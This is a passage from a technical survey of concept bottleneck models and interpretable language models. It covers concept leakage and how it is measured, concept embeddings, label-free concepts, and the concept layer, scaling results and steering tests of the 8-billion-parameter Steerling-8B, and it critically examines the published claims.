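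A birdwatcher who can't name the species may still see that the bird is large, so she sets s to 1 and leaves the other concepts unchanged. The scores become 1.6, 3.6 and 0.4, and the probability of "raven" rises to 85%, which changes the label to "raven". She also learns that the network mislabeled the bird because it misjudged its size. An ordinary network doesn't allow this kind of correction, because even a successful probe for size doesn't show which activations to change, or by how much, to alter size alone.

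### The results of 2020

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One was to identify 200 bird species in the CUB dataset of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The other was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten clinical measures such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint.

| Training | Birds: share misclassified | Knees: root mean squared error |
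|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not hurt performance and may have improved it. The sequential version needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The bottlenecks got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

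To simulate an expert, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with their true values. Two corrections per X-ray reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird accuracy also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several randomly chosen groups of attributes. Independently trained models gained the most from corrections on both tasks, as one would expect, since their label predictors had learned from true values. But in a joint knee model trained with λ at only 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error.

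That last result didn't look alarming in 2020, but it now looks like the most important one in the paper, because it means that a unit can predict the concept it is named after without representing that concept.

### How an activation carries more than its name

Suppose two equally common species of crow share every concept on the list. A label predictor that uses only the true concept values can't do better than chance at telling them apart. If the activation for "black wings" is 0.95 for both, the concept loss is 0.05 and the task loss is 0.69, which is the loss from giving each species a probability of 0.5.

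If the activation is instead 0.95 for the first species and 0.85 for the second, both still count as "yes", so concept accuracy remains perfect and the average concept loss rises only to 0.11. A label predictor that computes 100w − 90 outputs +5 for the first species and −5 for the second, assigning nearly all the probability to the correct species in each case. The task loss falls to 0.01. With λ = 1, the total loss has fallen from 0.74 to 0.11, and the number labelled "black wings" now also encodes the species. Raising λ increases the penalty for this, but a smaller gap between the activations, combined with a larger weight, could still separate the species with a lower concept loss.

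Researchers call this leakage. It can cause a wrong prediction even when a person's input is correct. If someone sees a crow of the second species and sets "black wings" to its true value of 1, the label predictor computes +10 and confidently predicts the first species.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a bottleneck sequentially on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so the correct labels gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network still predicted odd or even from the two concept activations with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that an activation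 reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it preserves some of the data's layout. The activation for "is a four" tracked the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties were present, but the bottleneck had units for only two. A model given the true values of those two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, and in a quarter of such pairs each case has exactly one of the two properties, so the model can only guess. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999. Each unit also predicted the third property fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75.

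Higher accuracy can therefore be a sign of leakage, which *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines as the amount by which a network's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. A well-chosen list of concepts can raise both accuracy and readability, but any accuracy beyond what the concepts can support must come from other information.

### Measuring leakage

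Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage one concept at a time. Let I(a; y) be the mutual information between a and the label, that is, how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about y, and let H(y) be the total uncertainty about y. For a concept with true value c and activation ĉ, the leakage score is

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

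A score of 0.05 means the activation resolves 5% more of the uncertainty about the label than the true concept does. A similar score measures the extra information the activations carry about each other.

Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage entirely. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers supplied the true concept values, the λ = 0.1 model stayed as accurate as a label predictor trained on those values, but the λ = 0.01 model fell 67 points short of that predictor. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is informative but can't replace testing with true concept values.

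A low score isn't always good either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs that represent concepts more richly, and 0.002 for an energy-based design. The energy-based design scores so low because it predicts the label from the image without relying on its concepts.

### Hard concepts

The simplest remedy is to round each activation to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. The crows' 0.85 and 0.95 both become 1, which removes the extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. Unrounded activations still gave high accuracy, but rounding reduced it to near 50%, as expected for unrelated concepts.

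Concept bottlenecks can have severe drawbacks. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three hard and three soft designs on photographs of birds and on two collections of everyday objects and animals labelled with their parts. In a soft design, the label predictor receives graded activations or whole vectors.

| Dataset | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
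|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, and many classes share the same parts, so a classifier given the true concepts reaches only about 12% accuracy. The hard bottlenecks therefore come close to the best accuracy the concepts allow, while about 60 points of the soft bottlenecks' accuracy come from information that the concepts' names don't cover. This extra information doesn't show up in concept accuracy, which was at least 98% for all six designs on this dataset.

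On all three datasets, Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in the hard designs and more in the soft ones. Hard designs also lose information about how the concepts are related, since rounding discards uncertainty. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a fix by Havasi and colleagues (2022), who predict the concepts one at a time so that each prediction can use the earlier ones. This is slow, so a later method models the concepts' joint distribution directly. Both methods are among the hard bottlenecks in the table, and neither performs nearly as well as the soft ones when the list of concepts is too short.

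Rounding each concept to yes or no also leaves plenty of room for hidden information if there are many concepts. Eight such values are enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and the bird bottleneck has 112. The bird results, where hard bottlenecks match the ordinary network, therefore need to be checked for hidden information.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

The original bird dataset records what one person saw in each photograph. Koh and colleagues considered these labels too noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species, so every crow is labelled as having black wings, even in photographs that hide them. Most later work does the same. A network trained on these labels can get every concept right by recognising the species and, in effect, looking up its attributes. This reverses the intended order, in which the network predicts the species from the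 concepts.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted labels agree with the individual photographs' labels only about 82% of the time. A network that reported only what each photograph showed would therefore score about 82% on the voted labels, far below the 95 or 96% that bottlenecks usually achieve. The best classifier the researchers trained on the individual photographs' labels identified 37.5% of the birds. That is about half of what published bottlenecks report, though it isn't a strict ceiling, since the labels contain mistakes and leave out shades that an image shows.

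This also explains how a hard bottleneck can have 73% accuracy and almost no measured leakage. The leakage score measures how much information about the species the activations contain beyond what is in the concept labels. If the labels already identify the species, the activations have nothing to add.

Much of the extra information comes from the network's access to the whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues limited each concept's activation to evidence from one small patch of the image, and tested how well a simple classifier could predict the species from the activations. Species accuracy fell from 72% with a full view to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Concept accuracy on the voted labels also fell, from 96% to 90% and 76%, because some attributes don't fit in a small patch.

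Even when the evidence for a concept was local, it was often in the wrong place. With voted labels, activations for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but activations for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The head is the most distinctive part of many birds, so the model used it to predict concepts about other parts. The architecture alone couldn't correct this, but training on labels for each photograph raised the body figure to 46%. The head figure fell to 59%.

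### Side channels and concept embeddings

If the list of concepts is incomplete, designers can add unnamed units beside the named ones, hoping that these will hold the missing information and keep it out of the named units. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this in their test with three properties, but the spare unit didn't reliably learn the missing property and sometimes held information about the other two. Unnamed units also let the network bypass the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found in *Concept Embedding Models* that correcting the named concepts in models with both kinds of unit had little effect on accuracy.

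They proposed to widen each concept instead. A concept embedding model computes two vectors from the image for every concept, v⁺ for when it is present and v⁻ for when it is absent, along with a probability p that it is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

v = p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻.

If the network gives "large" a probability of 0.2, it passes on 0.2v⁺ + 0.8v⁻, where v⁺ is the vector for "large" and v⁻ is the vector for "not large". If a person corrects the concept by setting the probability to 1, the network passes on only v⁺. During training, the program randomly makes such corrections to a quarter of the concepts so that the label predictor learns to respond to them.

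Concept embeddings were up to 45 percentage points more accurate than plain bottlenecks on artificial tasks. On photographs of faces, with only six concepts for 256 classes, they beat even a network trained without concepts by about 5 points. Correcting the predicted concepts improved accuracy further, and a few wrong corrections did little harm.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues themselves suggest that this robustness arises because the vector for the wrong answer still carries useful information about the label. Both vectors depend on the image, and nothing limits them to the concept. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the design favours accuracy over interpretability rather than escaping the trade-off between them, as its inventors had hoped. Saralajew and colleagues measured the effect in bird networks trained on concept labels for each photograph. The concept embedding model identified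 67.5% of species. A classifier that saw only its concept probabilities reached 52.2%, and one that saw them rounded to yes or no reached 38.8%, close to the 37.5% that the true concept labels support. About 15 percentage points therefore depended on what the vectors carried beyond the probabilities, and another 13 on the exact values of the probabilities.

The concept probabilities a person sees can also fail to reflect the evidence in the image. Saralajew and colleagues tested a model trained on voted labels by blurring the part of the bird that a concept referred to. The concept's probability fell by only 0.03 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases.

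### Penalties on excess information

Another approach keeps soft activations but adds a loss term to discourage them from carrying information they shouldn't. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises the information that the concept layer keeps about the image, and reports less leakage and higher accuracy on both classes and concepts. The penalty could raise accuracy if it also prevents overfitting, but it can't supply information that a short list of concepts lacks.

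*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the usual concept loss trains an activation to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. Its minimal bottleneck adds a penalty meant to keep out information that the concept doesn't determine. In tests by Alshami and colleagues, it had the highest accuracy of any bottleneck on birds (74%) and on Pascal-Part (83%), but its concept accuracy was only 72% and 77%, while every other design had at least 95%. Such a penalty needs as much tuning as λ does, and these figures suggest that a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another.

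### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a network restricted to an incomplete list will be too inaccurate to use. It is better, on this view, to let the missing information through and make sure that corrections still work. The method adds the task loss that results when every concept is set to its true value:

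L_int = L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept layer, including any unnamed units, after all corrections. A network does badly on this term if it does not use its concepts or if it stores essential information in the activations that corrections overwrite.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested a hybrid with 500 unnamed units on the bird task, using only 22 concepts. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without those units. Both networks predicted the concepts about equally well, and corrections now worked in the hybrid. Their label predictors also relied on similar evidence. For a given species, an average of 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted units were the same in both networks, about as many as in two independent bottlenecks with different random starts.

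This counters the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but it doesn't make the whole network readable. The additional 26 points come from unnamed units, and a person who examines the 22 concepts can't tell when those units determined the answer. That may be fine for someone who wants to supply hints to an accurate classifier, but the unnamed units may be what matters to someone who needs to know why it refused a loan or missed a tumour. It seems fair to call such a network partly readable, provided that somebody measures how large the unnamed part is.

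### Concepts without human labels

Every method described so far needs people to label the concepts. Labelling the 11,788 photographs in the original bird dataset for 312 attributes each took about 3.7 million judgements. For knee X-rays, radiologists have to do the labelling.

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labellers with two existing AI models. They asked GPT-3, a language model, to list each class's most important features, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed phrases that were too long, too similar to a class name, or too similar to each other. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to rate how well each remaining phrase fitted each training image. Next, they trained a layer on top of an existing network so that each unit's activations followed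 CLIP's ratings for one phrase. They discarded the units that matched poorly and fitted a label predictor with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

This took at most 20 hours on a single graphics processor and produced the first concept bottleneck model at the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The model used 4,505 concepts on ImageNet and reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. On four other datasets, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points. Part of the drop on ImageNet came from the small number of weights in the last layer, since the ordinary network reached only 74.4% with a similarly sparse last layer.

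In label-free bottlenecks, the concept names are less reliable than the classification accuracy. Each unit is trained to match CLIP's rating, so a unit called "long beak" can recognise long beaks no better than CLIP does, and CLIP may give a high rating because the whole bird looks like a species with a long beak. Jeon and colleagues, as cited by Saralajew and colleagues, deleted the region of the image that a concept referred to and found that activations in label-free bottlenecks kept 87 to 90% of their value. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) calls the accurate localisation of such concepts an unresolved problem. In the correction test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), setting every concept to its reference value raised accuracy in three other kinds of bottleneck but sharply lowered it in the label-free one, whose label predictor had been using class information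 in the exact activations. These units are useful for classification, but this evidence suggests that their names often describe something that only correlates with what they detect.

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) have a model describe each image in ordinary sentences, then train a classifier on the text alone. They describe this as free of leakage by construction, and it does prevent extra information from reaching the classifier through graded activations. However, it can't ensure that the descriptions are true, and a caption that names the species would explain very little about how the model identified it.

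Other methods first find features in a trained network, often with the sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier, and then name them. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from a pool of such features and adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that best explains the current bottleneck's failures. Across eight image and text datasets, it needed fewer concepts than other methods that work without labels, and its accuracy stayed close to the ordinary network's. People still have to check the concepts, but a shorter list makes this easier.

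How coherent discovered concepts appear depends on who or what evaluates them. Alshami and colleagues examined five concept discovery methods and found that the image regions behind a single concept often had little in common, especially when the relevant parts were small. They then applied two automated tests for polysemantic units. On the first test, which has a language model describe the regions, all five methods scored as highly polysemantic. On the second, which compares the regions' visual features, the concepts scored as mostly single-meaning. They trust the second test, which they designed, because it agrees with earlier studies of human users.

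## A concept layer in large language models

The concept bottlenecks described so far choose one label for an image. A language model has to choose a token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of around 100,000 at every position in texts on any subject. No list of named concepts covers all the information this requires, so a language model with a concept layer must either be limited to a narrow task or have another place to represent the remaining information.

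Early concept layers had narrow uses. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built them into models that classify or generate text. Automating the labelling let them use classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts, and they report the same accuracy as an unconstrained model. *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that these models remain tied to particular tasks and take their concepts from another language model. Ismail and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with one unit per concept. The models predicted sequences about as well as ordinary models. Changing a concept's value altered the corresponding property of the generated proteins three times as much as the baseline methods did.

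Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, announced an 8-billion-parameter model for general text in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026). Madsen and colleagues, including Ismail, later published the full recipe. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling-8B fills in blanks. During training, a program hides some of the tokens and the model predicts them from the rest. To write, the model starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills them in, and moves on to the next block. The researchers call this causal diffusion. Because the model learns to treat a blank as missing information, they can measure a word's influence by comparing it with a blank.

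### Three terms in every score

At each position, the model's 32 transformer layers produce 4,096 activations, which form the hidden state h. In an ordinary model, the last step takes the inner product of h with a vector W_y for each token y. The result is that token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

- The known part, k̂ = k₁K₁ + … + k_nK_n, adds up the directions of 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1.
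- The unknown part, û = u₁U₁ + … + u_mU_m, does the same for 101,196 concepts that have no labels and that the model forms during training.
- The residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, is whatever remains.

Because the last step is linear, the score splits in the same way:

score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

Suppose the model is filling a blank in a match report and "goal" has a score of 4.0. The concept "football" has an activation of 0.9, and the inner product of its direction with the vector for "goal" is 2, so it contributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. "Ice hockey" contributes 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, the unknown concepts contribute 1.4, and the residual contributes 0.5. Setting the activation of "football" to zero and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the score to exactly 2.2.

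This exactness follows from the definition of the residual, so it is less significant than it seems. Even if k̂ and û were random vectors, the residual would make up the difference and the three terms would still add up to the right score. When the residual is present, the layer's output equals h, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, so this "bottleneck" doesn't block anything. An edit to a concept works only if the residual keeps its old value, because recalculating the residual would cancel the edit.

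Madsen and colleagues tried a real bottleneck by removing the residual from a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. This clearly hurt performance, at least at that size. The loss stayed well above that of the version with a residual, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36% (guessing gives 25%). They judged the penalty too large and kept the residual.

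The concept layer still has superposition in the sense used here, because nearly 135,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions have to overlap. Madsen and colleagues write that it sidesteps superposition because each concept has its own direction. The layer provides a list of the directions and a separate activation for each, so nobody has to search for them afterwards. It doesn't explain how the 32 layers below it arrive at those activations. Madsen and colleagues are clear about this limit, and promise answers to specific questions about an output, not an account of the whole model.

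### Where the labels come from

The named concepts require labelled text, and Madsen and colleagues found no suitable collection, so they built an automated labelling system called Atlas. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, most about 150 tokens long, and had an existing language model write 10 to 15 tags for each. They grouped the resulting 14 million distinct tags by similarity into 80,000 clusters. They discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had the language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates. The final list ranges from "Mediterranean cuisine" to "dropout regularization in recurrent networks", and includes about 130 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to AI alignment.

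Tagging the whole training corpus this way would have been slow, so they trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million of the passages. It then assigned concepts to all 11 billion passages used to train Steerling-8B.

The annotator's labels are noisy. The researchers had a language model rate how strongly each concept was present in its passage, on a scale where 2 means a tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. The annotator's labels averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for labels derived directly from the tags. The same model had written the tags and named the clusters, which could have made it lenient, but human raters gave small samples scores about 0.4 higher. A small human study also supports the concept names, but the annotator can still attach a good name to the wrong passage.

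### Four losses and a schedule

The training loss has four terms with equal weights:

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep.

L_LM is the usual loss for guessing hidden tokens. The concept loss trains the named activations to match the labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the method first combines the concept's activations at the hidden positions into the probability that it occurs at least once:

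P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_T).

Here k₁ to k_T are one concept's activations at T positions. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give P = 0.78. The loss, averaged over all concepts, is −log P if the passage has the concept's label and −log(1 − P) if it doesn't. One strong activation is enough to make P high, so the model can learn for itself which words express the concept.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts leave out. If k̂* is the known part computed from the true labels, the loss is the average over positions of

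‖û − (h − k̂*)‖².

If û matched this target and the predicted named concepts matched their labels, the residual would be zero.

The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the named ones. Let the rows of Φ and Ψ be k̂ and û at N positions, with their averages subtracted, and let d be 4,096. Then

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(N − 1)),

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix ΨᵀΦ. This is zero when no coordinate of û has a linear correlation with any coordinate of k̂, but the two can still share information through a curved relationship. In the main training run, the reconstruction and independence losses change only the part of the network that computes the unknown concepts.

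None of these terms prevents the model from relying on the residual. Dropout works like a penalty on this reliance rather than a hard constraint. It randomly sets residual values to zero during training, at a rate of 0.1 at first and 0.3 later.

The named activations are poor early in training, and relying on them could also cause leakage, so Madsen and colleagues feed in the true labels at first. The probability of using them falls from 1 to 0.5 during the main training run of 1.2 trillion tokens. In a smaller test, letting it fall to zero in this phase did not change performance, but the concepts' directions matched their names much less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

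The probability reaches zero only in a final phase of 150 billion tokens, to match ordinary use, where no true labels are available. In the same phase, the researchers limit each position to its 32 strongest named concepts and 128 strongest unknown ones, which makes explanations much shorter. Without true labels, the named activations are fully exposed to pressure from L_LM, so this is the phase where one would expect leakage, but none of the researchers' readability metrics measures it.

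### What the scaling experiment shows

Madsen and colleagues set out to test the belief that interpretability is a tax on performance. They compared four families of models: ordinary left-to-right models and causal diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each family they set four compute budgets, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of training. At each budget they trained four to six sizes of model, giving the smaller ones more text, and fitted a curve to find the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted power laws to the best sizes and losses:

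best size ∝ C^a, lowest loss ∝ C^b,

where C is compute. They also estimated a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

| Family | Budgets (10¹⁸ FLOPs) | Size exponent a | Loss exponent b | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 6, 10, 30, 100 | 0.528 | −0.060 | 1.86 |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 10, 30, 110, 309 | 0.621 | −0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | 6, 10, 30, 100 | 0.632 | −0.053 | 2.66 |
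| Diffusion with concepts | 10, 30, 110, 309 | 0.686 | −0.072 | 1.94 |

For both backbones, the concept versions have a higher loss at nearly equal compute. In their June 2026 summary of the results, Madsen and colleagues describe "the same slope and a small constant gap". An earlier company post, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, calls the difference "a fixed tax". Both claim that the gap doesn't grow, which is weaker than claiming there is no gap.

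The fitted slopes differ, however. Ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 13% for ordinary left-to-right models and 15% for those with concepts. For diffusion models, the reductions are about 11% without concepts and 15% with them. The 90% confidence intervals for the loss exponent don't overlap in either pair. If these fits held at larger scales, the lines would eventually cross and the concept layer would improve predictions. The lower loss floors fitted for the models with concepts also imply this, although those floors are very uncertain.

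Madsen and colleagues give a more plausible explanation. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% at 8 billion. The layer holds back the smallest models most, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. This explanation is probably right, but it also means the fits can't show whether the gap is constant. A gap that shrinks at first because the layer's relative size is falling could level off, keep shrinking or grow again at larger scales.

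The budgets in the table also span a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" the researchers describe, a factor of 17 for the ordinary families and 31 for the concept families. Steerling-8B used about 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly 250 times the largest budget for a concept family and 760 times the largest for an ordinary one.

A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is a good forecast for such a large extrapolation, and a plain power law would have missed by 0.47. The result shows that engineers can use small models to plan a larger one with a concept layer. They can't tell from it how much the layer itself affects the loss, because nobody trained an 8-billion-parameter model without the layer on the same data.

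### Four measures of readability

More surprisingly, Madsen and colleagues claim that readability itself improves with scale. They track four metrics. Two are the training losses, concept loss and independence loss, measured on new text. Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from the known and unknown concepts rather than the residual. Concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a concept's name matches the tokens its direction promotes most.

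All four measures improved with compute for both backbones, but compute alone explained only 49 to 75% of the variation between models (R²). Treating model size and amount of data as separate predictors raised this to 62 to 94%. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detected concepts better and kept known and unknown concepts further apart, while more data mainly improved alignment, so no single split of a compute budget between model size and data is best for all four. The table gives the diffusion models' fits and the two forecasts for Steerling-8B.

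| Metric | Better when | R², compute only | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 0.75 | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.50 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | Higher | 0.64 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The evidence that scale improves the independence loss is weak. Madsen and colleagues highlight that the loss was better than the forecast from compute, but it was two and a half times as high as the forecast from model size and data, which fits the small models more closely. The loss also rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, and rose again, to 2.86, when they later trained the model to follow instructions.

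The concept loss is hard to interpret because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one passage. In the researchers' test of the annotator, passages had about eight labels each. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability could have a loss of about 0.0023. A loss of 0.002, rounded to one digit, could therefore come from a model that detects concepts quite well or from one that barely detects them. Precision and recall for each concept would be more informative, although the missing labels would make them hard to measure.

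An average alignment of 3.77 means that the promoted tokens mostly fit the concept's name, with some noise. But alignment measures only a concept's effect on the output, so a concept named "football" could promote the right words and still switch on in the wrong passages.

### How much do the named concepts contribute?

A concept contribution of 0.876 might suggest that people can read 88% of each prediction. The formula is

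(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|),

so the figure combines named concepts with three times as many unnamed ones. Madsen and colleagues don't report the share of the named concepts alone. In the example of "goal", the concepts contribute 3.5 of the 4.0 points, or 88%, but the named ones contribute only 2.1, or 53%. The same total would be possible with a named share of 80% or 5%.

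The named concepts may account for only a modest share of the combined figure. Their labels mostly describe what a passage is about, while many tokens depend on grammar, punctuation or the exact wording of the previous sentence. The reconstruction loss assigns all of this to the unknown concepts. In tests on a smaller model, the combined figure fell from about 0.90 to 0.80 when the researchers compressed the unknown concepts' directions to save memory, which suggests that these concepts contribute substantially to it.

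Because it uses absolute values, the measure also counts contributions that cancel out. If the known part adds 10 to a score, the unknown part subtracts 10 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 95%, although the residual accounts for the entire net score. A part that adds the same amount to every token's score also counts in full, even though it has no effect on the probabilities. A better measure would be how well the model predicts with the unknown concepts and the residual removed.

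### The 8-billion-parameter model against its peers

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. One of these, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and random guessing would get 25% of them right.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | MMLU | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
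| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 45.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 65.9 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 64.3 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 65.4 | 60.0 |

The researchers say that Steerling-8B is within about 10% of these models on average. This is roughly correct, since its score of 51.6 is 11% below the six models' average of 57.8. But two much weaker models lower that average, and the other four lead Steerling-8B by 8 to 16 points overall and by 17 to 20 points on MMLU. The researchers also say that Steerling-8B beats models trained with comparable compute. This is true of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but not of LLaDA, which scores 10 points higher with about twice the compute. LLaDA is the most similar of the six to Steerling-8B because it also fills in blanks.

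Some of this gap probably comes from two mistakes that Madsen and colleagues describe in the main training run, rather than from concepts. They hid too many tokens in the second half of the run, and the MMLU score fell to 29.8% by the end. They also included only about 100 billion tokens of mathematics and code. The final phase corrected both mistakes, raising MMLU to 46.4%. It also raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14% to 44%, which is still below LLaDA's 70%.

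After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks. LLaMA2 scored 27.9 and DeepSeek 37.4, while the three stronger models with reported results scored between 51.7 and 55.4.

These comparisons support only the conclusion that a model with a concept layer can match older open models with half their compute. The models also differ in data, training method and compute, so the comparisons neither show nor rule out a large loss in performance from the layer. Isolating the layer's effect would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model without it.

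### Changing the output through a concept

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people can change the model's output through its named concepts. They added a concept's direction to the hidden state in several transformer layers, before the split into three parts. A language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept, and from 0 to 2 for its quality. They combined the two ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low.

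At the end of the main training run, this method scored 1.02 across 72 concepts, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Training had not included such edits, and the model had not learned to respond to them.

In the final phase, they therefore trained the model directly on edits. One new loss rewarded a high activation for the added concept, and another rewarded words associated with it. The score rose to 1.15, about what prompting had achieved. In a separate comparison, adding this training left benchmark results almost unchanged.

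A concept's direction usually has a negative inner product with some unrelated tokens, so subtracting the direction to suppress the concept also raises those tokens' scores. When the researchers subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", the model became more likely to produce words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They solved this by lowering only the scores that the concept had raised.

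An outside test by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Interpretability without actionability*, had less encouraging results. They asked Steerling-8B to spot medical emergencies and other hazards in short descriptions of patients. Of 132 hazards in cases written by a physician, it detected 47 and missed 85. They then overwrote the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each case's type of hazard. Oddly, the best of their five main settings switched these concepts off, which corrected 17 of the misses but spoiled 25 of the correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, which was not a statistically significant difference from switching off the hazard concepts.

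This is evidence that the named concepts gave no useful control over this task, but it doesn't show how well the model works in general. Basu and colleagues describe the 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 8% of them are, so the list may lack the distinctions that triage needs. They chose concepts by their activations, not their names, and overwrote those activations instead of using the method that the model had trained on. They also scored free-text answers by searching for keywords. The model chose its words partly at random, so some answers might have changed without any edit.

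## Sparse activations and built-in dictionaries

Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts are trained without labels that define their meaning. Engineers can constrain only the form of such features, usually through activation sparsity, which allows only a few features to be active on any one input. Researchers hope that a network trained this way will form features that people can recognise and name afterwards.

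### Why fewer active features are easier to read

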